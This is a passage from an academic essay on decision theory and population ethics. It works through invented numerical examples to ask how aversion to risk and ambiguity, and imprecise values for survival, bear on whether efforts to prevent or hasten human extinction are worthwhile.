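The fourth premise depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose, in an invented case, that a miserable future (−100) has probability 0.1, extinction (0) has probability 0.3 and a happy future (+100) has probability 0.6. The chance of avoiding misery is 0.9, so the score is

−100 + 100(0.9)ᵏ + 100(0.6)ᵏ.

Now reduce the probability of extinction by a small amount, 7*d*, and divide it between the happy and miserable futures in the ratio 6 to 1. The 0.9 becomes 0.9 − *d* and the 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 6*d*. For small *d*, the score changes by approximately

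100*kd* × [6(0.6)ᵏ⁻¹ − (0.9)ᵏ⁻¹].

This is negative when (0.9/0.6)ᵏ⁻¹ exceeds 6, so when *k* is above 1 + ln 6/ln 1.5, or about 5.4. Someone that risk averse would value Sheila's second reserve at about two species, which is far beyond Buchak's limit. Anyone less risk averse would welcome the reduction in extinction risk, even though it makes a miserable future more likely.

The same method works for other probabilities. Let *h* be the probability of the happy future and *m* that of the miserable one, and suppose that these futures are equally far from zero and that everything else is worth roughly nothing. If reducing extinction risk raises *h* and *m* in proportion, the reduction looks bad when

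*k* > 1 + ln(*h*/*m*) / ln((1 − *m*)/*h*).

| *h* | *m* | Reducing extinction risk looks bad if *k* is above | Value of an even chance of 100 or nothing at that *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 25 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 1.4 | 38 |

The last row has Pettigrew's probabilities. His threshold is lower than the first row's because his happy future is so unlikely. This outweighs the fact that his happy future is a hundred times as likely as his miserable one, compared with six times in the first row. When *k* is 1.5, the weight on the happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then counts for almost five times as much as the happy one. If someone gives a long happy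 future even a 10% chance, and still thinks it a hundred times as likely as a miserable one, Pettigrew's conclusion follows only if they are more risk averse than Buchak considers reasonable.

Pettigrew tests his result by changing some of the numbers. If *k* is at least 1.5, the ranking of the two charities stays the same for any probability of extinction, and for much larger or smaller effects of the donation. When *k* is 1.5, however, the ranking can reverse if art, science and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses quite easily if both charities spend part of the money on making good futures more likely, although it is much harder to reverse when *k* is 2.

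The shape of the risk function matters too. A donor with the risk function *r*(*p*) = 0.4*p* + 0.6*p*² values an even chance of 100 birds at 35 birds and an 80% chance at about 70. A donor with *k* at 1.5 values them at about 35 and 72, so the two would seem almost equally cautious in everyday choices. But the first donor's function never reduces the weight of a small chance below 40% of its probability, and with Pettigrew's numbers the donor prefers the Happy Future Fund. Ordinary risk aversion is therefore not enough to support the fourth premise. We would also need to know how people weigh chances of 1 in 100,000, and we can infer very little about that from Sheila's choice of reserve.

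### Whose attitude to risk should count

In Pettigrew's second argument, the leader of eight climbers, roped together, reaches a dangerous section of a mountain and has no time to consult the others. She knows that five would want to go on and three would want to turn back, though all agree about the chances and how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that we should give extra weight to cautious people when our choices might harm others. Buchak, in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, similarly argues for putting more weight on the worse consequences of climate policy. Studies suggest that most people are risk averse, and Pettigrew expects future people to be too.

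Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that people who think the leader should turn back in the climbing case are probably relying on a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This duty also allows a surgeon to perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation because the patient might be very cautious.

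They also question whether a person's attitude to risk is part of their interests. If it isn't, there is usually little reason to defer to it when protecting those interests. If it is, a puzzle arises, which they illustrate with two policies that affect only two people, A and B.

| Policy and person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, A | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
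| First policy, B | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy, A | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Second policy, B | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Risk-weighted expected utility allows both people to prefer the first policy. A likes the certainty, and B, who will probably get nothing either way, prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. If *k* is 2 and the small benefit is worth 1, both prefer the first policy when the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200. But the two policies always produce the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which, so an impartial government should apparently be indifferent between them, even though both citizens prefer the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests.

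Mogensen uses a similar case to argue that Pettigrew's principle does not suit the utilitarians it is meant for. A government must choose between two policies with the same total benefit, but everyone affected prefers one of them because of their attitudes to risk. Respecting those attitudes surely means choosing the policy they prefer, but a utilitarian has no reason to favor it, since the totals are equal. Pettigrew's method adds up the benefits before applying the risk function, so it allows the government to pick the policy that nobody wants.

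Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we owe people a justification for the attitude to risk we use, rather than for the choice that results. He imagines two risk-averse people who could either have 2 units of utility each for certain or face a gamble that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. Both prefer the certain 2, but the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4, so a utilitarian must choose it whatever attitude to risk they use. Pettigrew accepts this result. He thinks utilitarianism determines which outcomes are best but leaves the attitude to risk open, so we can let the affected people's attitudes decide which one we use. Mogensen answers that if producing good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, there is no moral reason to prefer those people's attitudes to anyone else's. That seems right. A utilitarian may adopt the affected people's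 attitudes, but needs a further moral principle to explain why everyone must.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist. Mogensen argues that someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in the futures where they don't exist, and so has no risk-weighted expected welfare for us to respect. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but they are a small part of the long-run future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or have a different child later who will certainly be satisfied. The first child would grow up risk averse and the second risk seeking. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours having had the other, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

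These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone should support hastening extinction, but they do not affect Pettigrew's first argument, in which risk-averse donors follow their own attitude to risk.

### Reducing misery directly

In a separate reply to the first argument, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that a donor who fears a miserable future could work to prevent permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming instead of trying to end humanity. If both approaches reduced the chance of misery equally, preventing these things would be better whatever the donor's attitude to risk, because it would make happy and middling futures more likely rather than extinction. The Quiet End Foundation would be the better choice only if it could prevent much more misery for the same money.

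A peaceful extinction is doubtful, because it would need everyone to stop having children. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that anyone who seriously tried to hasten extinction would have to use violent or painful means, such as weapons for a great-power war. These might fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors worse off. In Pettigrew's model, every increase in the chance of extinction makes a miserable future less likely, so the model leaves out the risk that a failed attempt would make the future worse.

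Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case that counts against risk-weighted expected utility. Two planets will both become dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 0.3, or both become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 0.7. With *k* at 2, letting civilisation continue scores worse than extinction, even on one planet. Humanity could end itself immediately, or first wait to see whether it can reach the other planet and end civilisation there, which has an even chance of being possible. Ending civilisation on both planets would be best by the theory's own standard, which is a reason to wait. But they calculate a score of −2 for immediate extinction and −15.5 for waiting, so a risk-averse person can reject a chance to prevent a gamble they consider worse than extinction. This happens because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this reduces the weight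 on the best outcome by more than it reduces the weight on the worst.

### Many risks taken together

Risk-averse people often become bolder when they consider many gambles at once. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that governments with a long-term outlook should therefore take more social risks. He starts with an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. With *k* at 2 its score is −1 + 3(½)² = −0.25, so a government would refuse it. Three independent gambles of this kind score

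−3 + 3(7/8)² + 3(4/8)² + 3(1/8)² ≈ 0.09,

and the same government would accept them as a package. With a hundred, the chance of an overall loss is only about 0.04%. A government that expects to face many such choices could decide to accept them all, although it would have to keep to that plan even when a particular gamble looked unattractive.

The gambles must be largely independent. If the three either all succeed or all fail, their score is −0.75, and the government should refuse them. Stefánsson adds a second argument that doesn't require a package of gambles. If a government already expects a good but uncertain future, one more small gamble may hardly change its overall risk. In his example, accepting the gamble raises the score of society's future from 62.03 to 62.27, even though the gamble scores below zero on its own.

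Neither argument covers gambles that could cause extinction, as Stefánsson points out. Later gains can make up for ordinary losses, but not for extinction, because no gains can follow it. A society that takes fifty independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, has only about a 60% chance of surviving them all. Stefánsson concludes that a government that expects a favourable future should be more averse to extinction the further ahead it looks. His argument doesn't remove Pettigrew's difficulty either, because if a long future might be miserable, humanity faces that gamble only once and can't average the result over many independent attempts.

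### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists usually attribute risk aversion to each extra unit of consumption being worth less than the last. This can make an unlikely catastrophe dominate a decision, even when bad outcomes are given no special weight. Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, which he called the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

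The theorem assumes, first, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With the utility function −1/*C*, for example, where *C* is consumption, each halving of consumption doubles the harm. Second, it assumes that the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses get larger, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman derives the fat tail from the limits of our evidence. Even if the logarithm of future consumption follows an ordinary bell curve, we have to estimate the curve's width from a finite amount of data, and allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme results much more likely than if we knew the width.

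An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose present consumption is 1 and might halve *n* times. If the probability of *n* halvings is 1/4ⁿ, the harm of 2ⁿ contributes 2ⁿ/4ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ to the expected harm. These contributions shrink quickly and add up to 1. Now suppose the probability is 1/(10*n*³), which falls more slowly. Ten halvings contribute about 0.1, twenty contribute about 13 and thirty contribute nearly 4,000. The sum grows without limit as more halvings are included, although the chance of any fall in consumption is only about 12%.

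Weitzman states the theorem in terms of how much consumption people should give up now for one extra certain unit in the future. He sets a minimum level of future consumption and shows that this amount grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, because the most extreme losses outweigh everything else. Zero consumption, which we can read as extinction, is infinitely bad on this utility function. In Pettigrew's model, by contrast, extinction is worth almost the same as never having existed.

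William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are restrictive and don't hold for many kinds of uncertainty. If utility has a lower bound, or the tail is thin enough, the expected loss is finite. He also finds unlimited disutility hard to believe, since it would require society to pay almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of zero consumption.

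A bound on utility prevents an infinite result, but extreme losses still matter. In the fat-tailed example, the possible losses contribute about 1.1 to the expected harm if no catastrophe can be worse than ten halvings, and about 157 if the limit is twenty. So a government that accepts Nordhaus's point still has to decide how bad the worst catastrophe would be, and its policy may depend mainly on that decision.

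Antony Millner examines the main objections in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) and finds that those to fat tails apply only to Weitzman's original model, which economists could extend to avoid them. He considers the objection to unlimited disutility stronger, but it leaves open how society should value a catastrophe. Bounding each person's utility may not settle this, because some ways of combining individual utilities still make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society. Millner argues that the usual measures of social welfare are poorly suited to disasters that change how many people exist. He proposes a measure that takes population size into account, which gives catastrophes less influence on the total.

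## Uncertainty about the threat and uncertainty about the remedy

Ambiguity-averse governments were reluctant to adopt Change because they knew the survival chance under Hold but not under Change. In practice, nobody knows the survival chance under present defences either. If the evidence doesn't settle how large a threat is, a policy that reduces the threat may narrow the range of expected values, which gives an ambiguity-averse person an extra reason to choose it. So ambiguity aversion can count for or against efforts to prevent extinction, depending on where the ambiguity lies. It also matters whether people dislike ambiguity about how the world will go or about how much difference they themselves make.

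### Buchak's three programmes

Buchak compares three ways to spend a donation. A steady programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, produces a small benefit that she treats as certain. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, lowers the small probability of something terrible. An "existential lottery", such as a project to colonise Mars, raises the small probability of something wonderful.

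In her model, the terrible event is worth −100, the wonderful event 100 and anything else 0. The insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event by 0.01 and the lottery raises the probability of the wonderful one by 0.01, so each adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the expected value. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 if neither event happens and nothing otherwise, so it also adds 1 to the expected value. A donor who maximises expected value is therefore indifferent among the three.

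A risk-averse donor puts the insurance first, because it improves the worst part of the range of outcomes, and the lottery last. To add ambiguity, Buchak supposes that the insurance and the lottery might each change their probability by anything from 0.01 − *s* to 0.01 + *s*, where *s* is at most 0.01. The expected gain from either then runs from 1 − 100*s* to 1 + 100*s*. The midpoint is 1 and the half-width is 100*s*, so under the α-maxmin rule each adds

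1 + (2α − 1) × 100*s*

to the donor's score. The steady programme still adds exactly 1, so it wins if α is below 0.5. With *s* at 0.005 and α at 0.3, for example, the insurance and the lottery add only 0.8 each. They tie because a gain in expected value counts the same whether it comes from avoiding something terrible or from achieving something wonderful.

Buchak then combines the two attitudes:

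| | Risk averse | Risk neutral | Risk seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity averse | Insurance or steady programme first, lottery last | Steady programme first, the others tie | Lottery or steady programme first, insurance last |
| Ambiguity neutral | Insurance, steady programme, lottery | All three tie | Lottery, steady programme, insurance |
| Ambiguity loving | Insurance first, the others in either order | Insurance and lottery tie, steady programme last | Lottery first, the others in either order |

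The steady programme ranks first only if the donor is ambiguity averse. Buchak finds this surprising, since people often defend the certain benefit as the less risky choice. In her model, a donor who wants to avoid risk has a reason to buy insurance instead.

When a donor is averse to both risk and ambiguity, the ranking depends on which aversion is stronger. Suppose that the terrible and wonderful events each have probability 0.1 and that *k* = 2 in the donor's risk function. If the effects are known, the insurance adds 1.81 to the risk-weighted score, the steady programme adds 1 and the lottery adds 0.21. If the insurance might instead lower the probability of the terrible event by between 0 and 0.02, it adds between 0 and 3.64, and the donor prefers it to the steady programme only if α is above about 0.27.

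Buchak makes the averages equal to isolate the effect of these attitudes, and she doesn't claim that real programmes do equally well. Many advocates of existential insurance think it does far more good on average. If its effect could be anything from nothing to twice the average, a risk-neutral donor multiplies its average value by 2α. A donor with α at 0.25 therefore halves that value, which would hardly matter if insurance were a hundred times as good as mosquito nets. The possibility of harm matters more, because if the effect could be anything from minus one to three times the average, the same donor would give the insurance no value.

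### When the threat itself is ambiguous

In this model, only the effects of the insurance and the lottery are ambiguous. The donor knows exactly how likely the terrible and wonderful events are if nobody gives anything, so the insurance can only add ambiguity.

Buchak shows in the same article how a donation can remove ambiguity. A donor has $200 for two charities, A and B. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't. The chance that A's approach works is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the chance that B's works is 1 minus that. Giving everything to A has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5, while splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore splits it. But if other people have already given A a lot, the donor should give the whole $200 to B, because that reduces the ambiguity about what everyone's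 donations achieve together.

Efforts to prevent extinction can work in the same way. In an invented example, extinction is worth 0 and survival 100, as before, and the evidence is consistent with any risk of extinction from 1% to 20%. One programme, Shield, removes a tenth of the risk, however large it is. Another, Bonus, does not change the risk but produces benefits worth 1.5 whether or not humanity survives.

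| Risk of extinction without either programme | Neither | Shield | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99.1 | 100.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 82 | 81.5 |
| Midpoint of the range | 89.5 | 90.55 | 91 |

The maxmin rule selects Shield, because Shield's worst case is 82 and Bonus's is 81.5. An ambiguity-neutral government selects Bonus. Bonus's midpoint is 0.45 higher than Shield's and its half-width is 0.95 greater, so the choice switches at α = ½(1 − 0.45/0.95), or about 0.26. Here the strongly ambiguity-averse government is the one that works to prevent extinction. Shield helps most if the threat is large, so it raises the bottom of the range by 2 and the top by only 0.1.

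More pessimistic assumptions about the threat now strengthen the case for reducing it. If the government considers a risk as high as 50% possible, Shield's expected value ranges from 55 to 99.1 and Bonus's from 51.5 to 100.5. The threshold rises to about 0.71, so even an ambiguity-neutral government chooses Shield. A pessimistic assumption about Change had the opposite effect because it concerned the new policy rather than the danger the policy was meant to reduce.

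Shield's advantage depends on the government knowing that it works. Suppose the evidence is consistent with Shield removing anywhere from none to a fifth of the risk. In the worst case the risk is 20% and Shield does nothing, so its lower expected value falls to 80 and a maxmin chooser switches back to Bonus. Maxmin favors Shield only if Shield is certain to remove at least 7.5% of the risk, since 7.5% of 20 is 1.5.

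### Unnecessary or insufficient

An attempt to prevent extinction can make no difference, either because humanity would have survived without it or because it fails. These two possibilities affect an ambiguity-averse person differently. Suppose an altruist can work on either a nearby project that will certainly produce a benefit of 1 or a safety project meant to prevent extinction. A long future is worth 100. The safety project is certain to work if it is needed, but humanity might survive without it.

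| | Humanity needs the safety project | Humanity would survive anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby project | 1 | 101 |
| Safety project | 100 | 100 |

Now suppose instead that the safety project is certainly necessary but may be insufficient.

| | The safety project works | The safety project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby project | 1 | 1 |
| Safety project | 100 | 0 |

Under maxmin, an altruist who knows nothing about the probabilities chooses the safety project if it is sure to work and the nearby project if the safety project may fail. Because so much is at stake, anyone with an α between 0.01 and 0.99 would choose the safety project in both cases. The effect of ambiguity aversion is easier to see when the projects are more evenly matched.

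Suppose the chance that the safety project makes the difference is between 0 and 2%. If the project is sure to work, its expected value is exactly 100, and the nearby project's ranges from 99 to 101. If the safety project may fail, its expected value ranges from 0 to 2, and the nearby project's is exactly 1. In each case the two projects have the same midpoint, so even slight ambiguity aversion favours the safety project in the first case and the nearby project in the second.

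Most real efforts to prevent extinction could be either unnecessary or insufficient. Let *u* be the probability that humanity dies out even with the safety project, and *h* the probability that it survives even without it. The safety project has an expected value of 100(1 − *u*) and the nearby project one of 100*h* + 1. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours the safety project if the range for *u* is narrower than the range for *h*. In Buchak's model *h* is known and only *u* varies, so ambiguity aversion counts against the safety project. With Shield, *u* runs from 0.9% to 18% and *h* from 80% to 99%, so the range for *u* is slightly narrower, which counts in Shield's favour.

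The condition is simpler when a programme removes some share of the risk and the evidence allows every combination of risk and share. Ambiguity aversion then favours the programme if the ratio of the highest to the lowest risk is greater than the ratio of the highest to the lowest share removed. For example, if the risk is between 1% and 20%, its ratio is 20. A programme that removes between 2% and 18% of that risk has a ratio of 9, so ambiguity aversion favours it. But if the programme might remove none of the risk, the condition cannot be met unless the lowest estimate of the risk is also zero. An ambiguity-averse person may therefore care more about showing that a programme is certain to do some good than about estimating more precisely how much it does.

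### The state of the world and one's own difference

The expected values so far have measured how well the world goes, but donors often think about how much difference their money makes. Shield makes a difference of 0.1 if the risk of extinction is 1% and 2 if the risk is 20%, while Bonus always makes a difference of 1.5. A donor who applies the α-maxmin rule to these differences chooses Shield only if α is above about 0.74, while one who applies it to how well the world goes chooses Shield only if α is below about 0.26. Two donors with the same evidence and an α of 0.2 can therefore make opposite choices, and each can explain the choice by ambiguity aversion.

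The same happens with the safety project. It adds between 0 and 2 compared with doing nothing, whether donors doubt that it is needed or that it will work, and the nearby project adds 1. A donor who dislikes ambiguity about how much difference they make therefore chooses the nearby project in both cases. The distinction between the two doubts has no effect in Buchak's comparison of the three programmes, because the expected value of doing nothing is known.

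In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the distinction to defend the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They consider the objection that an ambiguity-averse altruist should fund mosquito nets rather than work on extinction, because we know from trials roughly how many lives nets save, while the effect of work on extinction is largely guesswork. They reply that this objection assumes the altruist is averse to ambiguity about how much difference she herself makes. An altruist has better reason to dislike ambiguity about the state of the world, and funding pandemic preparedness, for example, need not increase that kind of ambiguity. People are already very unsure how large the risk of extinction is, with the estimates Greaves and MacAskill cite ranging from about 1% to 50%.

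They illustrate the point with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Suppose you will already receive $100 if the ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and you can add a $100 bet on black from either urn. If the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, adding a bet on the 50–50 urn gives you a total expected payoff between $90 and $110. Adding a bet on the unknown urn gives you exactly $100, because you win exactly one of the two bets. Someone who dislikes ambiguity about their total payoff should therefore choose the unknown urn, even though the new bet is more ambiguous on its own.

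This reply removes the assumption that work on extinction must look worse to an ambiguity-averse altruist, but it doesn't establish that such work looks better. A programme that might do nothing or make matters worse can also widen the range for the state of the world. Greaves and MacAskill also argue more generally that ambiguity aversion is irrational. They describe this as a fairly widespread consensus, but cite philosophers who disagree.

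Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues add in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that the evidence for mosquito nets covers only their near-term effects. Saving lives now may have large and unpredictable effects on later generations, so even the difference a net makes could be very ambiguous. Among efforts to prevent extinction, estimates of the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence rest on better evidence than estimates for work on nuclear war, biotechnology or advanced AI.

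The same distinction applies to risk aversion. In the interview *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Greaves says that people who want to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction, because their own contribution is very unlikely to change the outcome. She expects people who are risk averse about how much value the universe contains to be keener to prevent extinction, though Pettigrew's miserable future is an exception. A donor can sensibly call mosquito nets the less risky choice even when Buchak's model implies the opposite, because the donor is thinking about the risk of having achieved nothing.

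### Why benevolence may require caring about the world

Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better. They measure the difference a person makes by comparing the outcome of an action with what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

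The two attitudes can conflict even without uncertainty. In one of their examples, a landslide has trapped people in a town, and a volunteer named Jon can help rescue them. If the disaster is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. Someone who always wants to make the biggest difference would hope for the severe disaster. That hope is hardly benevolent, but it does no harm in practice, because Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is and should help in either case.

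Uncertainty can make such preferences lead to worse choices. In another of their examples, the outcome depends on a fair coin.

| | Total value if heads | Total value if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 | 20 + *x* |

Both A and B have an even chance of leaving the world at 10. Otherwise A leaves it at 20 and B at 20 + *x*. If *x* is above zero, B stochastically dominates A, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But A is certain to add 10, which appeals to someone who is risk averse about the difference they make. With *k* at 2, B's difference scores (20 + *x*)/4 and A's scores 10, so this person prefers A whenever *x* is below 20. Greaves and colleagues conclude that the preference can't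 be purely benevolent, because nothing about the value of the world supports choosing A.

This objection doesn't apply to ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes, as Greaves and colleagues acknowledge. If one option stochastically dominates another under every probability function in the set, it also has the higher expected value under each of them. Subtracting the expected value of doing nothing from both options doesn't change their order, so the α-maxmin rule still ranks the dominant option higher.

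Their other objection applies to both attitudes. Two people, Bussaba and Rochana, can each bet on the 50–50 urn or the unknown urn. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the 50–50 urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10 + *x* lives.

Suppose *x* is 0.5 and the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on the 50–50 urn has an expected value of 5, while a bet on the unknown urn has an expected value between 4.2 and 6.3. If both women dislike ambiguity about the difference they each make and have α below about 0.38, both choose the 50–50 urn. Exactly one of them wins, and they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, but for a benefit of 10.5, so their caution makes the outcome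 certainly worse without protecting anyone.

Greaves and colleagues use the term "strong collective defeat of goodness" for cases where people agree about the probabilities, but every stable combination of their choices is certain to turn out no better than some alternative, and may turn out worse. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice while the others kept to theirs. This defeat can't happen when everyone maximises the same expected value using the same probabilities. The combination with the highest expected value is then stable, because nobody can improve on it, and no alternative could be at least as good in every case and better in some.

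The definition deliberately leaves out some ordinary failures of cooperation. Two friends may miss each other at lunch because each guesses wrong about where the other will go, or both may end up at the restaurant they like less because each expects the other to be there. Better information or a phone call would help them, but not Bussaba and Rochana, because even if those two agreed to use the unknown urn, each would still want to switch to the 50–50 urn.

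Greaves and colleagues also describe a case in which two people care only about the total value of the world, but one is risk averse and the other is not. Each makes the choice they prefer whatever the other does, and the result is certainly worse than another they could have reached. So collective defeat doesn't prove that anyone is too concerned with their own role. Greaves and colleagues suggest that the pair have failed to coordinate their attitudes to risk, as people may fail to coordinate their beliefs. That explanation doesn't apply to Bussaba and Rochana, who have the same attitude. The distinction is plausible, though Greaves and colleagues concede that the argument isn't completely conclusive.

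### Possible repairs

A defender of these preferences could say that people want their lives to be meaningful as well as benevolent. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one who gives everything to preventing extinction will almost certainly not have made the difference between humanity's survival and extinction. Greaves and colleagues agree that this may explain why the preferences are so common, but doubt that it justifies them, because many of these donors hope to find meaning through benevolence. Someone who openly values their own achievement for its own sake avoids that criticism, but can no longer claim to be acting only for the good of the world.

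Another repair is to arrange each option's outcomes from worst to best before measuring the difference. In the coin example, doing nothing becomes (0, 10), A becomes (10, 20) and B becomes (10, 20 + *x*). The differences are then (10, 10) for A and (10, 10 + *x*) for B, so even a risk-averse person prefers B. But these are no longer the differences the person would make if the coin landed heads or tails, which were supposed to be what the person cared about.

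People could also consider the difference they make as a group. Bussaba and Rochana would then see that they are certain to achieve 10 by choosing the 50–50 urn and 10.5 by choosing the unknown one. Greaves and colleagues accept that this prevents strong collective defeat within the group, but ask why the group should include only those two. A larger group leaves out less of what affects the world, so they think extending it is likely to lead back to ordinary benevolence. Buchak leaves open whether giving is an individual enterprise, in which other people's donations are part of the background, or a collective one, in which donors ask what all their money does together. The collective view also requires a way to combine the donors' attitudes to risk and ambiguity, which may differ.

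The simplest solution, and the one Greaves and colleagues favour, is to apply any aversion to risk or ambiguity only to the overall value of the world. In the urn example, this doesn't guarantee the best result. If α is below about 0.38, Bussaba and Rochana might both stay with the 50–50 urn, because the total would become ambiguous if only one of them switched. But if they agreed to both use the unknown urn, a benefit of 10.5 would be certain, so neither would want to break the agreement.

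## When the value of survival is itself a range

A government might know the exact chance of survival under every policy and still be unable to compare the policies, because it might have no single value for survival. An outcome's value is imprecise if a range of values is admissible and nothing picks out one of them.

### Goods that no common scale ranks

Suppose, in an invented example, that a long future would contain slightly more suffering than happiness, but also a great deal of science, music and other achievement. Many people think achievement has some value apart from the happiness it brings, yet nobody has a scale for weighing a symphony against a toothache. Let the future's welfare come to −20, and let its achievements be worth 120 if they count fully. If *k* is the weight on achievement, survival is worth

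−20 + 120*k*.

If any weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, survival is worth anything from −20 to 100, with extinction at 0 as before.

Philosophers call two outcomes incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good either. For example, someone might be unable to rank a peaceful future against a brilliant one, and then learn that one person in the peaceful future will have one fewer headache. If the two futures had been exactly equal, this would make the peaceful one better, but most people would still be unable to rank them.

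Even a person who knew exactly how much suffering and achievement lay ahead would still assign survival a range of values, so the range doesn't represent ignorance. Two futures can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap. For example, a future with the same achievements and a welfare of −15 is worth between −15 and 105, and it is better than the original future at every weight.

### When an extra life is neither better nor worse

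People also disagree about how much it matters that future people exist. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, starts with the simplest way to compare populations, which is to add up everyone's welfare, counting good lives as positive and bad lives as negative. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves a population only if the person's welfare is above some fixed level. Thornley then defines critical-range views, which replace that level with a range. A life above the range improves the population, and a life within it makes the new population incommensurable with the old one.

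Suppose survival would add 10 billion people, each with welfare 10, and the critical range runs from 0 to 12. At a critical level of *c*, each person contributes 10 − *c*. With people counted in billions, survival is worth 10 × (10 − *c*), which is 100 if *c* is 0 and −20 if *c* is 12. With ten times as many people, the range would run from −200 to 1,000.

This calculation takes each level in the band in turn, but there are other ways to use an interval. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show in *The structure of critical sets* that critical-band and critical-range utilitarianism, two common theories of this kind, are not always equivalent, although earlier researchers had assumed equivalences between such theories.

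The lower end of the range comes from a critical level of 12, which has some unattractive results. At that level, adding 100 million people with welfare −100 is worth 0.1 × (−112), or −11.2, which is better than the −20 from adding 10 billion people with good lives. Thornley objects that critical-level views can't avoid certain "sadistic" conclusions, and this is an example. A critical-range view doesn't rank the miserable population higher, because the order reverses when *c* is 0, but a maxmin chooser would.

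The procreation asymmetry, a related view with wide appeal, holds that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains why "neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good". Suppose Afryea has welfare 5, and Beom-seok could exist with welfare 5 or 6. If adding him at either level were exactly as good as leaving him out, the two outcomes in which he exists would be equally good, yet the one where he has welfare 6 is plainly better. So on this view, the outcomes with and without an extra good life must be incommensurable.

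| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The unequal pair is no worse than Afryea alone, since it only adds a good life. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So the equal pair can't be worse than Afryea alone, even though Afryea has lost a unit of welfare. Adding Beom-seok, which was supposed to be neutral, has cancelled her loss. By similar reasoning, it could cancel a gain, so that Afryea at 6 with Beom-seok at 1 would be no better than Afryea alone at 5. Mogensen follows the philosopher John Broome in calling this kind of neutrality "greedy".

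Greedy neutrality undermines a familiar argument for extinction. The argument is that if miserable lives count against continuing the human race and happy lives count for nothing, even a few miserable people make it better to stop. Mogensen replies that this assumes a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing, which believers in the asymmetry have strong reason to deny. But the reply also weakens the case for survival, because the neutrality of billions of extra lives may cancel whatever other value humanity's continued presence has, such as the value of its culture.

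The asymmetry corresponds to a range of critical levels that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Raising the critical level always lowers the value of survival, so that value has no minimum. A maxmin chooser who took this range literally would reject any increase in the chance of survival, whatever else came with it.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

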